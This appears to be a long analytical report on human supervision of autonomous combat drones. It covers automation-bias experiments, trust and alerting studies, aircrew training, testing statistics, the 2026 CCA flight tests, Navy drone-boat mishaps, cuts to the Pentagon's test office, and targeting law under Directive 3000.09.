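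Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, civilians switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials with AI advice and cadets in 3.9%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the rates were 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets, after adjustment for factors such as age and attitudes to AI.

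The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, but the groups still differed in how often they took it after adjusting for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference. However, the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the study can't show which part of a cadet's education helped. The cadets paid more attention to the adviser's record. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6% when it was still in testing.

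Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in 44% to 45% of trials, and conclude that military education had not reduced distrust of algorithms. This is doubtful because about half of the advice was correct, so the figure would mean that people rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations. The figure probably includes trials in which people's first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change.

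### Measuring trust in a dogfight

Researchers have looked for signs of trust that instruments can record in flight, because a questionnaire after landing comes too late for a warning that the pilot is trusting the software too much. Some of this work was part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which also ran the X-62A dogfights.

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes a live-flight study of nine pilots. In each of nine scenarios, an autonomous agent controlled the pilot's aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot managed a wider mission. The researchers recorded how often pilots switched the agent off, how often they looked up to check on it, and how hard they were working. A comparison with the pilots' own ratings suggested that all three measures could indicate trust.

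None of them shows whether the trust is justified. A pilot who rarely checks the agent may trust it too much or may have learned that it is very reliable. Highland and colleagues left this to future work. For the same reason, the fact that the X-62A safety pilots never had to take over in the dogfights is good evidence about the software's safety on those flights, but little evidence of whether the pilots would have caught a mistake.

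A system that helps a pilot supervise an autonomous agent needs an estimate of how well the agent is doing. Taylor's team tried showing one in a virtual-reality cockpit, with a display such as "75% chance of win in next 30 seconds". Pilots liked a simpler indicator of whether the aircraft was attacking, defending or neither. The chance of winning was hard to calculate, and a wrong estimate could mislead the pilot about how the agent was doing.

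### Showing reasons and uncertainty

In 2022, the National Academies listed 57 research objectives, which covered open questions such as what an AI should show its supervisor and when, who should trigger a change of control, and how to train people and machines together. Researchers have since tested partial answers, but rarely with enough people to reach firm conclusions.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles with help from an agent that recommended two plans for each mission. The display showed either the basic plan, the plan with the agent's reasons, or the plan with the agent's reasons, the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. Each participant completed eight missions with each display, and the agent's first choice was wrong in three of them.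 Participants made better decisions and trusted the agent more when the display explained more, and they did not take longer or report a higher workload.

Other early studies found that showing uncertainty had a more mixed effect. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding this information did not increase trust further. Information about uncertainty should sometimes reduce trust in a machine, so this result isn't necessarily a failure. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of a similar display, found that showing uncertainty seemed to make the display harder to use but improved people's performance. A buyer who relies only on pilots' preferences could therefore choose the worse display.

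All of these people worked at desks. If a pilot needs three seconds to read B's reasons, the delay matters little when B proposes a new search area, but it takes up nearly a third of a ten-second limit. Taylor also found that the software revised its assessment several times a second, faster than a pilot can follow, so a display has to smooth out the changes. A short reason such as "radar indicates jet, camera indicates light aircraft" would help the pilot in the patrol more than a percentage, because it shows what to check.

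### Alerts and handing back control

An alert can direct a supervisor's attention to the right place. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested this with 25 American students, most of them in military training. Each student used four large displays to command a simulated convoy escort with three semi-autonomous drones, and the researchers twice called the student away for another task. An eye tracker recorded where the student was looking. If the student missed an important change for three seconds, the software showed a message, changed a colour or made a box blink.

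Students performed significantly better with the alerts, and 88% did not notice that the system was giving them extra cues. Because the alerts appeared only when someone had missed something, they also avoided most of the clutter that leads people to ignore warnings. The method seems to work in the air too. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes a system that helped pilots in live combat manoeuvres divide their attention between other tasks and an agent that was supposedly flying the aircraft. The pilots did better at their tasks, had a lower workload and reported more trust, which is a benefit only if the agent was trustworthy.

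These alerts point to changes the software has already detected. A pilot also needs to know when B has left its operating conditions, which are the places, weather, opponents and tasks for which testers approved it. Software can easily check measured limits such as visibility or position error, but it may not recognise a new kind of decoy, and the absence of an alert could then make the pilot more confident. The closest evidence is a laboratory study, cited by Taylor, in which any of four cues about the automation's quality helped people calibrate their trust. Taylor concludes that a cue should appear only when the person's trust needs correcting.

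An alert often leads to a handover, in which the pilot takes back a task, so the alert should come early enough for the pilot to understand the situation before taking over. A useful handover message would tell the pilot what B was doing, why it needs help, and what it will do if nobody responds. In a review of automation for pilots, the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory also stresses that the display should cover the near future as well as the present.

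Designers must also decide whether the pilot can refuse a handoff. The Army laboratory has studied voluntary and forced handoffs as separate design choices. A pilot who can refuse may, when overloaded, leave a task with software that can no longer do it. A forced handoff avoids that but may give the pilot a new job in the middle of a dogfight. For the patrol, it seems safer than either option to have B request a handoff and, if the pilot doesn't accept, break off and circle somewhere safe.

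### Training together

Crews can improve quickly at checking a drone's proposals. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) tested 40 young military aircrew at the French air force academy. The aircrew flew a low-level route in virtual reality while a drone proposed a target every 90 seconds. They had up to ten seconds to decide whether the drone's description of the target's position matched the picture. Eighteen then spent 45 minutes at an ordinary computer practising 160 such decisions, with feedback after each. All 40 flew again the next day.

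| Group | Errors before | Errors after | Response time before | Response time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised for 45 minutes | 48% | 25% | 7.5 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Did not practise | 51% | 43% | 7.9 seconds | 7.1 seconds |

Half of the proposals were correct, so random guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. Before practice, these aircrew did no better than that while flying, so their approval would have been almost worthless as a check, even though a person had considered every proposal. After practice, they were still wrong one time in four.

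The practice used the same kind of decision as the test, and the second flight came only a day later, so the results don't show how long the skill lasts or whether it helps with other decisions. If crews needed 45 minutes of training after every weekly software update, each person would spend 39 hours a year on it. A programme could reduce this by repeating the training only when an update changes what the crew sees or how the aircraft behaves.

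Debriefing can help crews learn how a particular version behaves. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes the laboratory's work with the Air Force's experimental CCA unit to bring an AI assistant into debriefs of CCA missions. A crew that learns why B turned north can correct its expectations before the next flight, provided the explanation comes from B's recorded data.

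Training should also include drone failures. If the drone is right in every exercise, the crew learns that checking it is a waste of time. Crews also need regular practice at doing the drone's job themselves, or they won't have the skill to recognise a bad answer.

### Making people stop and think

A forced pause makes the supervisor wait or complete a task before approving a proposal. A delay alone may achieve little, because a pilot can let five seconds pass without examining the evidence. Asking for the pilot's own judgement is better. The fighter's display could show A's radar report and B's camera picture without either jet's classification, let the pilot choose "military", "civil" or "unsure", and only then reveal the software's classification. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs against automation bias made people engage critically with the advice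 and check it independently.

In both their own experiment and the nine-country survey, everyone gave an answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them less likely to accept wrong advice. The cadets might have accepted wrong advice more than 8% of the time if the display had shown B's label from the start. Neither study compared the two orders, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The delay from a pause is easy to estimate. In the French study, trained aircrew needed six seconds for one simple judgement. A missile 20 km away and closing at 1,000 m/s arrives in 20 seconds, so that judgement would take almost a third of the time available. Pauses therefore suit missile defence poorly, but six seconds is a reasonable delay before firing at a contact that might be a civil aircraft and poses no immediate threat. A commander should decide before take-off which approvals need a pause.

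### From simulators to crews under fire

None of these experiments put trained crews in combat, and each differed from it in ways that matter.

| Experiment | People | Setting | Important difference from combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | Online survey | They had nothing else to do |
| Jei and colleagues | 25 students | Simulated command room | They weren't flying an aircraft |
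| Hurault and colleagues | 40 aircrew, average age 24 | Virtual-reality cockpit | Half of the proposals were wrong |
| Scielzo and Lin | 14 pilots and 14 novices | F-16 simulator | The system told them after each decision whether they were right |
| Highland and colleagues | 9 pilots | Live flight | Nobody was trying to kill them |

Training and experience probably help, as the results for cadets and for Lyons's fighter pilots suggest, but fear, fatigue and a heavier workload probably hurt. The experiments can't show which effect is larger, so their percentages are poor predictions for a squadron at war. Comparisons within the experiments are more useful. If practice halves errors in a quiet simulator, it will probably reduce them in the air too, though perhaps by a different amount.

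The frequency of mistakes may matter most. Researchers often make the advice wrong half the time to get enough errors to analyze, but nobody would field a drone that unreliable. If B is wrong once in 100 recommendations, its pilot will get used to agreeing and may accept a larger share of its wrong recommendations than the cadets did. An experiment at that more realistic rate would need 2,000 decisions to produce 20 mistakes.

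A squadron can collect this evidence during normal simulator training by planting mistakes in the system's recommendations without warning the pilots. If ten pilots each fly 25 sessions a year, with 40 recommendations per session, and instructors make one recommendation in 50 wrong, the squadron gets 200 chances a year to see whether a pilot catches an error. Recording workload and the time each pilot took can also show whether pilots miss more mistakes when they are busy. The squadron can repeat the exercise after each major update.

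## Testing the team before it is fielded

Before a squadron can plant mistakes in its training, somebody has to decide that the aircraft are fit to use. To make that decision, testers need evidence of how the pilot, the jets and their software work together. When the team adapts, that evidence is hard to collect and easily goes out of date.

### Why adaptive teams are hard to test

Suppose testers describe a patrol by ten factors, such as visibility, wind, number of contacts and state of the data link, and allow five values for each. That gives 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Flying them all at two flights a day would take more than 13,000 years. A few dozen well-chosen flights can include every pair of values at least once, such as thick haze with a failed link, but they will miss many faults that appear only when three conditions occur together. The trouble in the patrol required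 an unidentified contact, two sensors that disagreed and a lost link.

A jet's behaviour also depends on its teammates. B turned north because A had reported a contact, so testing B alone would never produce that turn. If another company's software replaces A's, B may act differently even though nobody has changed B. Pilots change too, and one who has learned that B tends to come back late may start recalling it early, which creates situations that never came up with a new pilot.

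Simulators can run far more cases than aircraft can fly, but they are simplified copies of the world. Suppose a simulator predicts that B will miss 10% of small boats, and B then misses 12 out of 50 in real flights. If the simulator were right, 12 or more misses would occur only about 0.3% of the time. The testers should correct the simulator's model of the camera or the sea before relying on results that depend on it.

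The overnight updates that the Air Force wants add to the difficulty, because results from an old version may no longer apply.

### From operating conditions to retesting

The Pentagon divides most of this testing into two kinds, described in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). Developmental testing gives designers feedback before initial production. In operational testing, the government checks whether a system works in realistic conditions before full-rate production. Live-fire testing, a separate category, covers how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is.

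A sensible sequence for the patrol would run through both kinds.

| Step | In the patrol | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| State the operating conditions | Visibility above 5 km, up to ten contacts, link failures of up to 40 minutes | Whether crews will stay within them |
| Analyse hazards | Ask what happens if A and B classify a contact differently | How often it happens |
| Simulate | Run 100,000 searches with varied weather, contacts and faults | Whether the simulator is right |
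| Fly substitutes | Put the software on an older drone, or on a crewed jet with a safety pilot | How it works with the new airframe |
| Fly the real vehicle | Start with one unarmed jet, then add the other jet and the fighter | How ordinary crews will use it |
| Exercise with ordinary crews | Have squadron pilots plan and fly the search, and cut the link without warning | How often rare failures occur |
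| Retest after each change | Repeat every test that the change could affect | Side effects that nobody expected |

The approval has to list operating conditions that a crew can measure, such as "visibility above 5 km" rather than "good weather." It should also cover what opponents might do. If testers tried only one kind of jamming, for example, the approval should name it.

The testers also return to earlier steps. If B does something odd over the sea, they add the cause to the hazard list, recreate the situation in the simulator and look for others like it. Substitute aircraft make this cheaper, because the testers can find many of the mission software's faults before they risk a new jet.

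Testers should keep some situations hidden from the developers for the retest. If the developers can see all 500 situations in the test library, they may produce software that handles those 500 well and others badly. Testers can keep another 50 secret and replace any they reveal.

### Analysing linked decisions on paper

Testers can find some problems before an aircraft is built. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method for doing this early in design. ("Left shifting" means doing work earlier in a project.) The method treats the person and the machine as two linked loops, each of which observes, orients, decides and acts. The loops may run at very different speeds, and they meet wherever one passes the other something to observe.

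The method has five steps:

1. Draw the person's and the machine's activities in parallel lanes.
2. Mark each point where one passes something to the other.
3. Ask a standard set of questions about how that exchange could fail.
4. Restate each general failure in terms of the actual job.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Six questions are about the machine, and one is about whether the person will use its output as the designers intended or will misuse, abuse or ignore it.

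| Property | General question | In the patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | How often does B identify small boats correctly in each kind of weather? |
| Bias | Do the errors follow a pattern? | Does B tend to label fast civil jets as military? |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | Does B become more confident if it receives one radar report twice? |
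| Stability | Can a small change in the input cause a large change in the output? | Does B's label flip back and forth near a threshold? |
| Uncertainty | Does the machine take account of confidence and report its own? | Can the pilot see how sure B is? |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the edge of the operating conditions? | What does B do as visibility falls towards 5 km? |

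Larwood and colleagues use the example of an imaginary airport where an AI system recommends a landing order for aircraft. They based it on an incident in December 2023, when an overloaded controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft with a fuel emergency. One possible failure is that the controller can't understand a recommendation in time. They trace this back to two causes, unusual data at the edge of the operating conditions and a recommended order that keeps changing. The failure could have opposite effects, because the controller might start to ignore the system or accept its recommendations without understanding them. One remedy they suggest is to watch for unusual patterns in how often operators accept the system's advice.

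The difference in speed also matters in the patrol example, where the pilot needed 13 seconds to respond to a message. If B changes its label every five seconds, the pilot will always be responding to an outdated one. A test of B alone could easily miss this, since each label may be reasonable when B sends it. Designers could make B keep each label for 15 seconds unless strong new evidence arrives.

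The list of questions stays manageable as the team grows. In a team of two jets and a pilot, each jet sends information to the other jet and the pilot, so there are four channels and 24 questions about the machines. Adding a third jet raises this to nine channels and 54 questions, which is still few enough to answer on paper.

Larwood and colleagues, of the British company Synoptix, demonstrate the method on a single invented system. They don't compare the hazards it finds with those found by other methods, and they leave the tracing largely to the analyst's judgement. They also call the validation of operating conditions an open research question. The method is still a low-effort way to decide what to test, though it doesn't estimate how often each failure would occur.

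### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a team flies $n$ patrols without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the patrols are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Testers can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. This approximation is slightly too high when $n$ is small, so the table uses the exact formula.

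| Clean patrols | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 43 | 6.7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A team must complete about 3,000 patrols without a failure to show that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000. At ten patrols a week, that takes nearly six years. If one patrol fails, the total rises to about 4,700. If the team is updated weekly, each version would get only ten patrols.

At a failure rate of one in 1,000 flights, 500 aircraft flying 100 times a year would have 50 failures a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. Abandoned searches would be a nuisance, but 50 crashes would destroy a tenth of the fleet.

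One failure in a short record is just as hard to interpret. The YFQ-42A's new autopilot had one crash in about 43 flights, an observed rate of 2.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.06% to 12%, or from one flight in 1,700 to one in eight. The record therefore can't show whether the aircraft was dangerous or the crash was bad luck, and the corrected autopilot needs its own flight record.

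These figures assume independent trials. If testers run 30 situations 100 times each in a simulator that always gives the same result for the same input, they have 30 trials, not 3,000. Thirty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, and only for situations like the ones tested.

Testers can learn more from each flight by deliberately causing problems. Suppose the link fails while a jet is investigating a contact on one patrol in 100, so that 3,000 ordinary patrols would include only about 30 such failures. If testers cut the link at that moment on 300 patrols and the jet copes every time, its failure rate in that situation is below about 1%. Failures of this kind should then affect fewer than one patrol in 10,000. This estimate depends on the one-in-100 figure and doesn't cover failures with other causes.

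Testers also learn more from measurements than from a pass or fail result. If B's closest approaches to the eastern line average 900 m, with a standard deviation of 150 m, B is very unlikely to cross the line through ordinary variation. If they average 200 m with the same standard deviation, B will probably cross it before long, even if every flight so far has passed.

### The CCA tests of 2026

The CCA programme has run several of these steps at once. Companies were still testing the aircraft while the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which develops tactics for them, was flying exercises.

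| Event | Real part | Simulated part | Results not made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards, April | Airmen prepared and directed a YFQ-44A | A forward base, with inert missiles | Number of sorties, faults, misread orders |
| Creech | Several sorties outside the usual test setting | Combat scenarios | Number of sorties, range, reliability |
| YFQ-44A missile firing, July | Launch of an AIM-120 | The target | Calculated miss distance, source of the target's track |
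| YFQ-42A missile firing, November | Launch of an AIM-120 from an internal bay | The target | Calculated miss distance, source of the target's track |
| Emerald Flag, December | Flight to Florida, then an exercise with crewed fighters | Not announced | All results so far |

The Edwards flights took place between 5 and 12 April. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* reports that the unit used a ruggedized laptop to load mission plans, start the automatic taxi and take-off, and send new orders in flight. The airmen also checked the aircraft before and after each flight, and loaded and unloaded the weapons. Anduril said the work needed only a handful of maintainers with a few days of training.

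The unit's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Jensen, said that a warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot, controlled the aircraft on every sortie. The exercise is therefore good evidence that trained airmen can operate it from the ground, but weaker evidence that they can keep it flying by themselves. A photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) describes Anduril technicians working on the jet alongside the airmen, and the local test wing supplied infrastructure and airfield support. Directing a jet from a laptop is also much easier than directing it from a fighter in combat.

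At Creech, in Nevada, the same unit practised operating away from a normal test site. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech* reports that the sorties demonstrated reliability and extended range, but gives no figures for either. It also describes the CCAs as integrated with crewed aircraft "in the local airspace", which could mean anything from flying a shared mission to safely using the same sky. The most useful development for testing was that the service's own operational testers, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, were there. The center's commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, wants to collect data at exercises like this one, well before the usual operational tests.

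The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes a more traditional progression for the missile firings. The YFQ-44A first carried inert missiles so that engineers could check its handling. Testers then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon, and used a simulated environment to confirm that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands exactly. The aircraft fired a real missile only after these checks, and only a person could decide to release it.

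*YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the YFQ-42A fired its own AIM-120 over the range at China Lake in November. Launching from an internal bay adds an engineering test because the missile has to leave the bay cleanly at high speed. According to Rogoway, the YFQ-44A has no internal bay and carries its weapons under its wings, so neither firing can substitute for the other.

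Both targets were digital, so the aircraft's sensors and the missile's radar had no real aircraft to find. The firings are good evidence that each jet can release a missile safely and pass it data, but much weaker evidence that it could shoot anything down. Each jet also has only one success in one attempt, which shows with 95% confidence only that its success rate is above 5%. Ten successes in ten attempts would show that the rate is above 74%.

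Emerald Flag should be a better test of the whole team. Lieutenant Colonel Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, said in September that it would be the first live demonstration of the complete CCA chain, Trevithick and Altman report. The drones are due to join older and newer fighters in a mock offensive against enemy air power, though Bartlett expected their part to be small. The exercise usually focuses on networks and command systems, so it could produce evidence about lost messages and late orders that the earlier events couldn't. But four aircraft in one exercise will produce far too few flights to measure a low failure rate.

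The Air Force awarded the production contracts on 17 June, before the two missile firings, the F-22 flight in October and Emerald Flag. Production normally starts before operational testing, because testers use aircraft from the first small batches. But every jet built before the tests are finished may need expensive changes. The Air Force can limit this cost by keeping batches small until it has results from ordinary crews.

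### Two mishaps with drone boats

A US Navy accident in 2025 shows how a team can fail in ways that tests of single vehicles would probably miss. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of a harbour in California when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the uncrewed boat had received an "inadvertent command" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The Navy paused the activity and added safety procedures, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused the command.

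A few weeks later, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, a second drone boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before the impact. Saronic had built one of the boats, and its rival BlackSea had built the other.

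Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a reprinted Reuters investigation, cites an anonymous person with direct knowledge who blamed both incidents on a mix of software failures and human error. These included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris defended the safety of its product, and the pause doesn't establish that the company was at fault.

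The CCAs similarly separate mission software from the vehicle's own controls, so their testers should consider both accidents. On a hazard list, the towing accident would appear as "the vehicle receives a command to move while people are close to it". A physical switch that disconnects the engine during towing would prevent the accident whichever program or person sent the command. To test for the collision, testers could stop one boat without warning in front of another, first in a simulator and then with cheap, slow boats. A failure rate can't be calculated from either mishap because the Navy hasn't published how many runs went well.

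### Early use by operators

The Air Force argues that putting prototypes in operators' hands lets crews find problems while they are still cheap to fix. Colonel Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said after the Edwards exercise that an "85% solution" available today is far better than a perfect one that never arrives. GAO found that 79 major weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability.

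GAO's 2025 audit also supports much of the approach. It recommends bringing in testers early, testing in repeated cycles and getting regular feedback from users. It found that the Pentagon's policies largely did not require these practices on the two acquisition routes that account for most of its spending on weapons. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly with five, and rejected one.

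Exercises reveal common faults much more reliably than rare ones. Over 20 sorties, a fault that occurs on one flight in ten has an 88% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 2% for a fault that occurs on one flight in 1,000. Early use will therefore reveal a confusing menu but probably not a rare failure that could kill someone. Whether 85% is enough depends on which functions are missing.

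Exercises can also make poor tests if the unit keeps changing its tactics and software as it learns. Learning is the purpose of the exercise, but these changes make it hard to combine the sorties into one record. Operational testers could fix part of this problem by setting some of the scenarios and pass marks in advance, and by recording every aborted flight and the software version used on each sortie.

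### Cuts to the independent test office

Someone outside the programme also has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Friedel's testers are separate from the developers but belong to the service that wants the aircraft quickly. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, which Congress created in 1983 after scandals over badly tested weapons, reports to the defence secretary and Congress.

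In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The stated justification, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), was that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the deployment of weapons. At the time, 106 of the office's 126 civilian positions were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

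GAO's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they didn't know well. A halted support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Civilian positions in air warfare, the area most relevant to the CCAs, fell from 14 to 4 and had recovered to 6 by January 2026. GAO's figures for all areas add up to 45 civilian positions by then, so the office seems to have regained some staff.

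The office's oversight list also fell, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. This drop exaggerates the loss of oversight, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). A better measure is the number of programmes per civilian position, which rose from about two to nearly six, or just under four with the January staffing.

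Rapid programmes may get the least scrutiny. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of the congressional armed services committees cite GAO's finding that only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a fast acquisition route were on the oversight list in February 2026. Staff at the test office worried that the services could use this route to avoid some tests. GAO also found in July 2026 that some programmes had entered a rapid route with immature technology, which delayed delivery.

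None of this shows that the Air Force has tested the CCAs inadequately. GAO's evidence about the risk of hidden faults comes largely from the office's own staff, who have an interest in its size, and GAO does not link any particular faulty weapon to the cuts. But the staff's concern is believable, because a person with three times as many programmes has less time to question each one. Reduced scrutiny also matters more for software that changes every week than for an aircraft that stays the same for years.

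The case for early use is therefore strongest when independent testers attend the exercises, see all the data and can delay wider use if the results are poor. Outsiders have less published information than they used to. According to the letter, all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. A squadron commander or an allied buyer may now have to ask the programme directly how many flights each software version has made, how many failed, and who outside the programme has checked those numbers.

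## Deciding who may authorise force

Good test results don't give anybody permission to fire. Before A or B can release a missile, people have to make four decisions:

1. Lawyers decide whether the weapon is lawful.
2. Officials decide whether to approve the whole system for service.
3. A commander decides whether this mission fits the system's operating conditions.
4. Somebody with the authority to do so decides to release the weapon at this target.

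Years may separate the first decision from the last, and approval at one step doesn't guarantee approval at the next. For example, an approved jet carrying a lawful missile still shouldn't fly a mission over a busy air route if testers have only tried the jet over empty sea.

### The law of targeting

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, covers every attack, whether a person or a machine decides when to fire. Three of its rules matter most here.

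The principle of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires them to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. The label "probably a military jet" is therefore not enough to justify an attack, because the label may be wrong, and even a military jet could belong to a neutral country.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. No sensor measures either the harm or the advantage. Shooting down a jet that is about to bomb a port brings a larger advantage than shooting down one that is taking photographs. The harm depends on where the wreckage falls, so the same attack could be unlawful above a ferry but lawful ten miles further on.

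Attackers must take precautions to spare civilians. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose a method and time that reduce the harm, and call off the attack if the facts change. If B could identify the contact by flying closer for four minutes, and nobody would be in danger meanwhile, firing before doing so would be very hard to justify.

A commander who lets a machine choose the time and place of an attack has to make all these judgements in advance, for the whole area and period. These judgements become less reliable as the period gets longer. For example, if the commander relies on the block being free of civil aircraft, and such aircraft enter at random once an hour on average, the chance that none enters is 85% over ten minutes, 37% over an hour and 2% over four hours.

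### Reviewing a weapon, and reviewing it again

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The UK Ministry of Defence's policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), relies on these reviews to show that British weapons are lawful. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a military department buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system.

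A legal review covers a weapon's intended use and doesn't approve any particular strike. Reviewing a missile that pilots have fired for decades is fairly simple. Software that chooses targets is harder to review because its lawfulness depends partly on its error rate. If aircraft A mistook one airliner in 20 for a military jet, lawyers should reject a plan to let it choose its own targets near an air route. They might still accept the aircraft if a pilot checked each target.

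The error rate can change with every update, so somebody has to decide which updates need a fresh review. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets different requirements for different changes. After the first operational tests, engineers must check that any further change hasn't weakened critical safety features. A new operating state needs its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require repeating operational tests on the whole system. A weapon that needed senior approval needs it again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the original approval.

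Applied to B, those requirements might work like this:

| Change | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| A corrected fuel calculation | Repeat the tests that it could affect |
| A new "escort" mode | Test the mode and every switch into and out of it |
| Retrained software for identifying aircraft | Measure its errors again, and send the results to the lawyers |
| Boats added to the permitted targets | Carry out new tests and a new legal review |
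| The same software facing a new kind of decoy | Test against the decoy, and narrow the operating conditions until B passes |
| Permission to choose targets while the link is down | Carry out a new legal review and seek senior approval |

The directive leaves the word "substantially" undefined, which is a problem for software with weekly updates. Suppose the approved version identifies 95% of aircraft correctly and each update lowers that by half a percentage point. No single update looks substantial, but after 20 weeks the figure is 85%. Reviewers should therefore compare each version with the one that officials approved, as well as with last week's.

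Performance can also fall without an update. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a model can test well but fail six months into service as its surroundings change or opponents adapt. Britain's rulebook for military AI, JSP 936, requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate", which largely leaves each programme to decide how often to monitor. An approval would be easier to enforce if it set a numerical threshold, such as an error rate in service that automatically triggers a new review.

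### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The directive's main categories depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It remains autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and rank targets, time the shot and steer the missile. An uncrewed aircraft could therefore carry out nearly all of an attack and count as semi-autonomous, provided the pilot had selected the target.

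A specific target group is a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, such as "those two jets" rather than "any jet of that model". Just Security points out a gap in this definition. If a commander sends drones to strike a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, the directive doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one. After 20 minutes at 10 m/s, a tank could be anywhere in a circle of about 450 km², so the safer reading is that the commander's selection has expired, as it would for the boat the pilot marked.

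The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a human in the loop, since the directive also sets out how officials can approve weapons that select their own targets. The human judgement can come earlier, when a commander chooses the weapon, area, time and kind of target. Just Security cites a 2016 US statement describing the standard as deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. The drawback is that two commanders could reach opposite conclusions about the same mission and both claim to comply.

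Even a Pentagon official has described the rule as stricter than it is, telling NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That may accurately describe US practice. Just Security found no reports of the United States fielding fully autonomous offensive weapons, but also no direct statement ruling it out.

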